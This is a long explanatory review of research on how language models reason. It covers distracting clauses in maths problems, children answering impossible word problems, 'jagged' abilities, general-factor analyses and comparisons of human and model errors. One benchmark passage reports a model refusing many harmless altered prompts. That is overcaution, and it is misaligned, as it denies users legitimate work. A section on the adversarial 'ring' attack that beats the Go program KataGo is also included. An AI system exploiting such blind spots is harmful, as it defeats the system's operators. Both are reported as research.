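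Mirzadeh and colleagues used clauses that sound more relevant, like the one about small kiwis. Every model they tested did worse, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Models tended to turn a phrase into an operation regardless of its meaning, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Showing some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause barely helped, and neither did showing them eight other problems whose solutions ignored such a clause. The researchers hypothesize that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. But some models that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better after seeing the solved versions, which is hard to explain if none of the models could reason at all.

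Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem. They had one model keep altering problems until another, DeepSeek V3, got them wrong, and then tried the successful alterations on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They found three such additions: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark about cats, and a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

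On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when an error after any of the three additions counted. Three independent chances to fail at 1.5% each would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time, even if the additions had no effect. When each addition is counted separately, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the remark about cats left it unchanged. That remark multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's answers by 1.24. Yet Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested answer, which had the largest effect on R1, isn't really irrelevant, since a person might take it as a hint.

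### How old is the captain?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models' training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, a model could learn to assume that every number in a problem has a use, as schoolchildren seem to do.

In 1980 a French institute for research on mathematics teaching published a famous demonstration. The primary-school team at IREM Grenoble (1980), in *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?*, asked 97 pupils, mostly aged about seven to nine, this question: a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? Of these pupils, 76 used the numbers to work out an age. The team then gave similar questions to 13 classes. It reports that 127 of 171 pupils in the younger classes took them seriously, compared with 23 of 118 in the older ones. (The article also puts the share of older pupils who worked out an age at about a third, which may include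 some who expressed doubts.)

The pupils were thinking about the problems as they calculated. One, asked for the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, chose to divide because adding and subtracting gave 130 and 120, which were too old for a shepherd, whereas dividing gave a plausible 25. Nine of 28 pupils in one class refused to work out a captain's age from his sheep, but then multiplied seven rows of four tables to get a teacher's age of 28. Another child, asked to work out his own age from the pencils in his pocket, answered 20. When the teacher pointed out that he knew he wasn't 20, he said it was the teacher's fault for giving him the wrong numbers.

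*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review by researchers in mathematics education, offers the explanation that pupils may know their answer is senseless but believe that a school problem needn't make sense and that the teacher expects a number. *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles* (1994) likewise attributes some of the answers of 10- and 11-year-olds to this unspoken "contract" between teacher and pupil.

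The same expectation could explain why a model subtracts the small kiwis. Someone who assumes that every detail has a purpose may decide that small kiwis don't count, and 185 is the correct answer under that misreading. This doesn't explain every failure, however. The Alice problem also contains an unneeded number, the number of brothers, but a model that leaves Alice out when it counts the sisters hasn't been misled by it.

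If models learned from their training data to assume that every detail in a problem is relevant, different training should weaken that habit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training models on problems with strong distractors improved their performance, including on problems unlike those in training. This suggests that the habit was learned and that training can reduce it.

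Nobody appears to have tested people on the altered problems from these studies. Shi and colleagues cite psychological research in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults, so we can't assume people would get a perfect score.

### What would count against reasoning

Any solver can lose accuracy when a problem gets longer or harder to read, so sensitivity to wording is evidence against reasoning only when three conditions hold. The change to the problem must not affect the answer or the difficulty of the steps. The solver must have reason to expect that some details are irrelevant. Its errors must depend on the wording, regardless of the situation described.

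A control for the kiwi problem would need several endings. The columns on the right show the answers that three kinds of solver would give:

| Ending | Uses every number | Ignores every added clause | Works out what the clause means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the kiwis were smaller than average | 185 | 190 | 190 |
| Five of the kiwis were rotten, and he threw them away | 185 | 190 | 185 |
| The weather was a bit warmer than average | 190 | 190 | 190 |

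The rotten kiwis matter because a model could pass the usual test by learning to ignore any clause near the end. Li and colleagues' paired car-wash questions use the same idea, since only one of the two errands requires the car. The sentence about the weather shows how much accuracy the model loses just because the problem is longer.

Researchers should give all the endings to both models and people, with and without a warning that some details may be irrelevant. If the warning removes the errors, the model had made a wrong assumption about the test. If a model still subtracts the small kiwis after the warning, and does so far more often than people do, that would be good evidence that it is matching phrases to operations on that kind of problem, but not evidence about its reasoning in general.

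### Which effects have shrunk

The stronger models now mostly ignore distractors in school arithmetic problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy. Scores on the altered problems give more weight to those whose text changed more.

| Model | Original problems | Reworded | With irrelevant sentences |
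|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, lost much accuracy to the irrelevant sentences.

Some recent models also withstand much harsher changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from a demanding American mathematics competition and reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag, or alternated the words of two problems, always explaining how to recover the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while openly available models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, so its scores are weak evidence about its reasoning.

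*QMFOL* (2026) reports that the performance of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined less than that of most models on logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant statements. Strong models still show smaller effects, however. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changes to words and added context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as that of openly available models, though Claude's largest drop was only about 6.5 points.

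Distractors still hurt performance considerably when the problem is hard and the added text is close to its subject. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, each with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. The passages lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

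| Models | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% |

Models that reason by default got more problems right than the others, but the misleading passage reduced their accuracy almost as much. When models were asked to explain their answers, their final answers followed from their written reasoning 85.9% of the time without the passage and 84.6% with it. So they mostly reasoned consistently from a wrong view of the problem, which looks more like a failure to select the right facts than an inability to connect them. But the experiment didn't include a neutral passage of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the extra text. It also didn't test human students, who would probably lose marks too if a graduate exam included a misleading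 paragraph.

Distractors can make reasoning models reason for longer, but longer reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent wrong answers. In Rajeev and colleagues' tests, 28.0% of R1's answers and 26.4% of o1's became more than one and a half times as long when a trigger sentence was added, though answers also vary in length when nothing has changed. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that as distractors become more similar to the question, reasoning gets longer and accuracy still falls. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14 to 20 points on Bengali maths problems. Akimitsu's models, by contrast, used no more tokens with the passage than without it, so the passage apparently prompted no extra checking. Models ignore unrelated text more easily. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models counted fruit almost perfectly despite remarks about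 subjects such as cognitive biases, however long they reasoned.

### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Researchers can also test reasoning by making a puzzle larger without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with several puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Reasoning models failed every version with more than five actor-agent pairs.

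*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that those versions have no solution. For a boat that holds k people, where k is at most 3, the puzzle is solvable only if

number of pairs ≤ 2k − 1

The larger puzzles used a three-person boat, which can carry at most five pairs across under the rules, while a four-person boat can carry any number. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore have scored zero on the puzzles that seemed to show a collapse. The rerun described in the reply used only solvable versions.

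Critics also objected to the use of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 moves for 15 discs. At five tokens a move, writing out the 15-disc solution would take over 160,000 tokens, more than many models could produce in one reply. A model might therefore reach its output limit before finishing, even if it was using the right method.

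If output limits cause the errors, models should make them only when the solution approaches those limits. Mistakes in much shorter solutions need another explanation. Asking for a program that prints the moves would avoid the limit, but textbooks contain such programs, so a model could reproduce one from memory.

Trying to solve an impossible puzzle may still be a mistake, but a test can detect it only if "impossible" counts as a right answer. Golsefid scored answers this way after rewriting the school problems so that they had no answer. When essential information was missing, the four models recognised this in 92% to 95% of cases. When the premise was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognised it in only 7% to 8% of cases, and usually carried out the sum like the pupils in Grenoble. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, recognised it in 47%.

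Golsefid's instructions asked for a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged the models to calculate, as a classroom encourages pupils to. But the models usually declined to give a number when information was missing, even though the instructions were the same, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Telling both pupils and models that they may answer "this couldn't happen" would show how much of the remaining failure comes from trying to give the expected kind of answer.

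## Does uneven ability show a different kind of mind?

AI systems often combine strengths and weaknesses in odd ways. Of the four models Golsefid tested, the one weakest at ordinary school problems was by far the best at recognising impossible ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. But Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles, which people usually solve.

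Researchers call an AI system's abilities jagged if they are very uneven by human standards. Jagged abilities may be a sign of an unfamiliar kind of mind, but they may also reflect the choice of tests or what developers trained the system to do.

### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, after an experiment with 758 management consultants. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks in developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 finished more tasks, worked faster and produced better answers. The other consultants analysed a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, 84% of them got it right, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those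 who also had the introduction.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the experiment measured how people performed when using it. Some consultants might have found the right answer if a fluent wrong one hadn't misled them. The result is good evidence that people can't easily tell which tasks suit a model, but it doesn't measure how uneven the model's own abilities are.

Later writers apply the word "jagged" to the systems themselves. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses it for failures that are local and hard to predict, as when a model answers one prompt correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to a similar one. The best models' inconsistency on *Humanity's First Exam* is an example. "Jagged" can therefore describe unevenness between abilities or within a single ability, and showing each kind requires different evidence.

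### Measuring unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness between abilities. For each task, they compare the model's score x with the human average μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all the tasks. Each z-score is capped at 3 and −3 so that one vastly superhuman score can't dominate the result. A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of 0. A mathematics competition marked out of 15 and a set of visual puzzles illustrate the method.

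| | Mathematics | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 (σ = 3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (σ = 22.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model's abilities look more even, mainly because it is much better at the visual puzzles. But full marks in mathematics would give a z of only 2.50, so the model had little room to improve there. On a harder mathematics test, the gap might not have narrowed.

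The index also depends on whose scores are averaged. The competition attracts strong mathematics students, whereas the people averaged for the visual puzzles aren't experts. If ordinary adults averaged 0.5 in the competition, with a standard deviation of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z in mathematics would be 12.7, which the cap reduces to 3. Its index would then rise from 1.50 to 2.01, even though its answers were the same. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a "human level" based on people of all ages and states of health may be easier for AI to reach than one based on healthy, educated people.

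Using people as the reference also guarantees that the average person looks perfectly even. In this invented example, a person and a model each work for an hour on three tasks:

| Task | Person | Model | Model's score if person = 100 | Person's score if model = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplications | 20 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Pages proofread | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Picture puzzles | 60 | 6 | 10 | 1,000 |

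If abilities are scored against the person's, the person scores 100 at everything and the model scores from 10 to 10,000. If they are scored against the model's, the model scores 100 at everything and the person scores from 1 to 1,000. On both scales, the person is relatively good at picture puzzles and the model at multiplication, so the two profiles do differ. But which profile counts as jagged depends on whose abilities are the standard. Morris and colleagues accept this, and call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept".

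A list of tasks based on tests designed for people will leave out many of the largest differences between people and machines, because those tests mostly contain things that some people do better than others. Their designers have no reason to include following a rope through a tangle, which nearly every adult can do, or reciting a novel after one reading, which hardly anyone can.

### A profile of ten abilities

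*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. Full marks would mean matching a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
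| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking score is the zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long prompts can hide this weakness. A model that rereads an entire project each time can work as if it remembered the project, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

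In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get 9 points for its speed, even though it is doubtful that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total score could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. But the profile probably exaggerates the contrast between AI systems and real people, because full marks represent mastery of every ability on the list, and most well-educated adults would fall short on at least one.

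As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page had no scores for models newer than GPT-5. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total more than doubled, but the ten scores became slightly less even, with their standard deviation rising from 2.7 to 3.1. The Gemini models, by contrast, became smoother on Morris and colleagues' two tasks. The tasks and scales differ too much for these two results to establish a general trend.

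Even within one kind of task, models may miss questions that people find easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared several families of language models, all now outdated, on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models resembled people in that they generally did better on questions that people found easier. But even the larger models had no range of easy questions on which they made no mistakes. A person who can add long numbers will rarely fail at short ones, so users could reasonably have expected the models to be reliable on easy questions.

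### A general factor

Models that do well on one test may also do well on others, whether or not their profile of abilities resembles a person's. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts as two) on 12 benchmarks. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it.

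To measure the pattern, researchers put all the benchmarks on a common scale, so that each varies equally, and look for the one weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This is the first principal component. (A first factor is similar, but reflects only the variation that the tests share.) If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, then

first component's share of the variation = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

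If 12 benchmarks were unrelated, one factor would account for 8% of the variation in scores. If their correlations were 0.79, it would account for 81%. Zhu found 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives a typical range of 40% to 60% for people.

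A single number therefore ranks models quite well, despite the philosophical case against one scale of intelligence. When Zhu withheld a benchmark of professional or agentic work and predicted scores on it from the average of the other benchmarks, the prediction accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%.

Part of the pattern may reflect progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the first factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no fall. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models arrived, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

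Even a perfect general factor would not give models a humanlike profile, because correlations ignore the average level of each score. If three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 on picture puzzles, the correlation is 1 and a single component accounts for all the variation. Yet every model is far better at mathematics than at picture puzzles. A person who scores 30 in mathematics and 96 on the puzzles has the opposite profile. Krakauer also mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, whose abilities are very different from ours.

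These analyses also use a narrow selection of benchmarks. Zhu left out the only one with images, because including it would have meant dropping at least 30 of the 96 configurations. The main analysis therefore didn't cover the kind of task on which current models do worst.

### A Go program with a blind spot

A system can also be uneven within the one domain it was built for. In the board game Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

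The attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a setting stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. But the attacking program lost to amateurs, so it was winning by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

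KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The original attack then stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again and tried two others:

- After another year of practice with these positions, KataGo still lost 56% of games to a new version of the attack.
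- Nine rounds of training against successive attacks produced a version that beat all the earlier ones. A fresh attack, trained with less than 5% as much computation as that version, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting.
- Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

The last result is evidence that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and may rarely have faced this kind of attack.

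The contest was somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the attacking program could practise against a copy that never learned from its defeats. No human champion has faced an opponent with that advantage, and such an opponent might find habits to exploit in people too. But this can't explain why the repairs worked so poorly. Amateurs easily learn to deal with the rings, and the variants look only slightly different to them. KataGo learned to resist particular variants without learning what they have in common.

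### Shortcuts and orbits

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but is not the rule the task was meant to teach. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Shortcuts are not unique to machines, since the horse Clever Hans used one too.

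Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for shortcuts by teaching a model a new task that depends on the same underlying facts as the old one. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. It did so almost perfectly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun follows a simple law:

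force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

A model that had worked out this law should need only a little further training to predict the forces. Vafa and colleagues gave the model that training, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force didn't depend on distance.

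Kepler predicted the planets' paths without Newton's law, so missing the law is hardly a nonhuman error. The test may also have been harder than it looks, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects its path around a much heavier sun. The transformer had only positions, whereas the comparison model that recovered the law received the masses directly. The transformer's more revealing error was to behave as if each sample had its own law, while Kepler used the same rules for every planet.

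A test with the board game Othello avoids the problem of missing information, because the moves fully determine the board. Vafa and colleagues took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The models often got pieces wrong, but the boards they produced allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. They had apparently learned as much about the board as their training objective required. This fits the view that errors reflect how a system was trained, and it suggests that excellent performance on one task is a poor guide to performance on closely related ones.

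*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) follows the same process in a small network. To predict well, the network had to compute a particular sum from its input data. It learned to compute this sum better for some inputs than for others, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions.

### Specialised animals and human experts

Very uneven abilities are normal among animals. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later, which few people could do. Biologists explain this ability by the bird's dependence on those seeds in winter. Its brain is made of neurons, like ours, so an animal's abilities can differ greatly from a person's without radically different machinery. Uneven abilities in AI systems are therefore only weak evidence of such machinery.

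Human experts can also lose their advantage outside the setting they trained in. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Like KataGo, they had become good at the positions they usually met. But a chess master facing a random position still knows how the pieces move and can work out whether one is under attack, whereas KataGo, in an unfamiliar position, misjudged whether its own stones were about to be captured.

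### What trends would favour each view

A profile at a single moment fits almost any account of AI errors, but the four main views predict different changes as systems improve.

| View | Trend that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing understanding | Repairs stop the known failures, but similar ones keep appearing just as often |
| Unfair comparison | Weak abilities improve when researchers change the test, without further training |
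| A different competence | Overall ability rises, but the weak spots stay in the same places even when developers train in different ways |
| A record of training | An ability improves when developers train for it, while the others change little |

KataGo's history up to 2024 mostly fits the first trend, although the repairs did make new attacks harder to develop. The rise in mathematics scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fits the last trend, because developers had begun to reward correct answers to mathematical problems. The score for storing memories stayed at zero, which is harder to interpret. These models' weights are fixed once training ends, so the zero could reflect their design as much as their training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. If that raised the score and more ordinary training did not, the weakness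 would lie in the architecture.

To follow these trends, researchers would have to fix the tasks and the human reference group in advance. They would also have to choose tests on which the best models still score far below full marks, because otherwise a profile could become smoother just because the tests had become too easy.

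## When people and machines make the same errors, do they think alike?

Two very different methods can produce the same wrong answer, so a shared mistake is not enough to show that people and machines think alike. Vision-language models, for instance, mix up the colours and shapes of objects much as hurried people do, but that similarity alone does not show that they process what they see in the same way. Reasoning is a good place to test whether shared errors reflect similar thinking, because psychologists have studied people's reasoning errors for decades.

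### Believable conclusions

People reason better when logic agrees with what they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. Most people can see that something is wrong with this argument: "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors." They are much more likely to accept "All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays." Both arguments have the same form, and both are invalid.

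In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to five language models, all now outdated. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Even after allowing for believability, people and models tended to do badly on the same individual arguments, and the models were more confident on those that people answered quickly. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) summarises later studies that found content effects in other kinds of logical inference.

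People and models were less alike on a puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. Solvers must choose two cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People often choose D and 3, the cards the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often, but more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. Both did better with realistic rules, such as a minimum age for drinking, although among people the benefit was clear only for those who took longer to answer. The models' wrong choices also changed somewhat with the scoring method, so the difference in errors is less certain than the finding that realistic rules helped both.

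### Everyday problems

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for content effects outside formal logic. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver must say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali (it is still north). People got 64% of such problems right when they involved distant things like cities, but 58% when they involved nearby things like paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map, where north stays put, while a painting brings to mind a room.

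The researchers gave 433 problems to 142 people and 46 models. The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two versions, one asking for an outcome and the other for a cause. People averaged 71%, and guessing would have scored 50%. Carelessness can't fully explain their mistakes, because people in a second group tended to miss the same problems when they were repeated later in the test, and wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

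Gemma 4 12B, an open model that got 61% right, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and version, its results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. This is high, but it overstates the similarity because it comes from the best match among many models and averages over many problems. Studdiford and Lupyan also wrote problems that differed only in an irrelevant object, and on those the correlation was 0.40, which accounts for about 16% of the variation. Gemma's results therefore predicted which kinds of problem people find hard much better than which objects mislead them.

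Changing one object in a question can greatly change people's answers. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people say that the coffee gets colder. When stew is on the table, fewer than 1% say that the stew does. This may not be a failure of reasoning, because people usually turn on a stove to heat something. A reader may assume that the stew is about to go on it, just as the pupils in Grenoble assumed that every number in a problem had a use.

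Stronger models resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%.

To find out what made the weaker models humanlike, Studdiford and Lupyan examined their attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The procedure was as follows:

1. Change the relation in a problem, for example from "north of" to "south of", so that the right answer changes.
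2. Separately, change an irrelevant object, for example from a painting to a mountain, so that the right answer stays the same.
3. Run the original problem, but replace one head's activity with its activity on a changed version, and measure how far the model's answer shifts.
4. Call the head content-sensitive if changing the object matters more, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation matters more.
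5. Switch off heads of each kind and see how well the model still matches people.

Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the models' resemblance to people, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same in everyday reasoning.

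The experiment is good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about people. For the problems that differed only in an object, the result was almost guaranteed, because a model whose answers vary with the object must have some part that responds to it, and removing that part will make the answers vary less. The result was less predictable in the main test, where much of the variation was between kinds of problem. But switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on people, who might produce the same pattern of errors in another way.

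### The rules behind wrong answers

A wrong answer is more informative when the solver has to construct it. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rules that people and models had used on puzzles they got wrong.

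For each puzzle, they started with a short program that solves it. They showed a language model a wrong answer and asked it to edit up to eight lines so that the program would produce that answer. They kept the edited program only if it produced the wrong answer when they ran it. This method reproduced 49% of the human errors they studied and 51% to 63% of the errors made by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (at three levels of reasoning effort).

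In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. That program works for the first two examples but not the third.

Such shortcuts were common in both people and models. The programs behind people's errors were shorter than the correct ones, by about 14 percentage points more than the editing procedure alone would explain. For models, the extra shortening ranged from 12% for Qwen to 29% for GPT-OSS at low effort. About a fifth of the human errors that the method could reproduce came from rules that fit only some of the examples, compared with 20% to 40% for the models. The most common error in both groups was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

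Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between model configurations it was 0.49 to 0.82, although half of those comparisons were between GPT-OSS at different levels of effort. The errors themselves also differed. Models more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number (10% to 16% of errors, against 5% for people), while people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring. Given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, a classifier identified the human one 65% to 69% of the time, but it did little better than chance for the two configurations that were more accurate than people.

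The method is biased towards concluding that solvers oversimplify, because its edits can shorten a program but never lengthen it. LeGris and colleagues corrected for this by also editing programs to fit correct answers, but the method still can't recover a mistaken rule that is more elaborate than the right one. Several programs can also produce the same grid, so each is only a candidate for the rule the solver used.

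Oversimplifying by both people and models is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Any solver, human or machine, will make such errors if it tries simple rules first and stops when one seems good enough. GPT-OSS's results fit this explanation, since its mistaken rules became simpler as its reasoning effort fell.

### Similar effects, different mistakes

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychological tests to text and gave them to 54 open models. In the n-back test, letters appear one at a time and the subject says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a different nearby letter. In the Stroop test, the subject names the colour of a word such as "red" and ignores its meaning. Models showed the familiar human effects on both tests, but the errors behind those effects were very different.

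| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| N-back: accepts an ordinary letter that doesn't match | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| N-back: accepts true matches more often than lures, by | 36.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Stroop: accuracy lost when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Stroop: gives the word instead of the colour | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Lures caused more false alarms than other letters in both people and the models. But a model that accepts a third of ordinary letters and barely tells lures from true matches isn't doing the task as people do. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect of lures doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

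The comparison isn't entirely species-fair, because the models could see all the earlier letters and nobody tested people on the text versions. Larger models also came much closer to people on the Stroop test, though not on the n-back. The experiment is therefore better evidence for caution in interpreting a shared effect than for a fixed difference between people and models.

Two systems can reach the same score by forgetting in different ways. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, asked 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, to repeat lists of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, and every model could repeat 20. The researchers then told the models to imitate a person with limited memory. When the models got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The models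 typically changed a digit or two in the middle and kept the rest.

The researchers also built a version that had to summarise what it read in four notes and answer from those alone. It came closer to human scores, but it often cut off the end of a list, which people seldom do. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for the models told to imitate them, and 94% for the version with four notes. The models imitating people still had the digits in their prompt, so their errors don't show how a model's own memory fails. They show that a system can produce errors because it predicts that people would make them.

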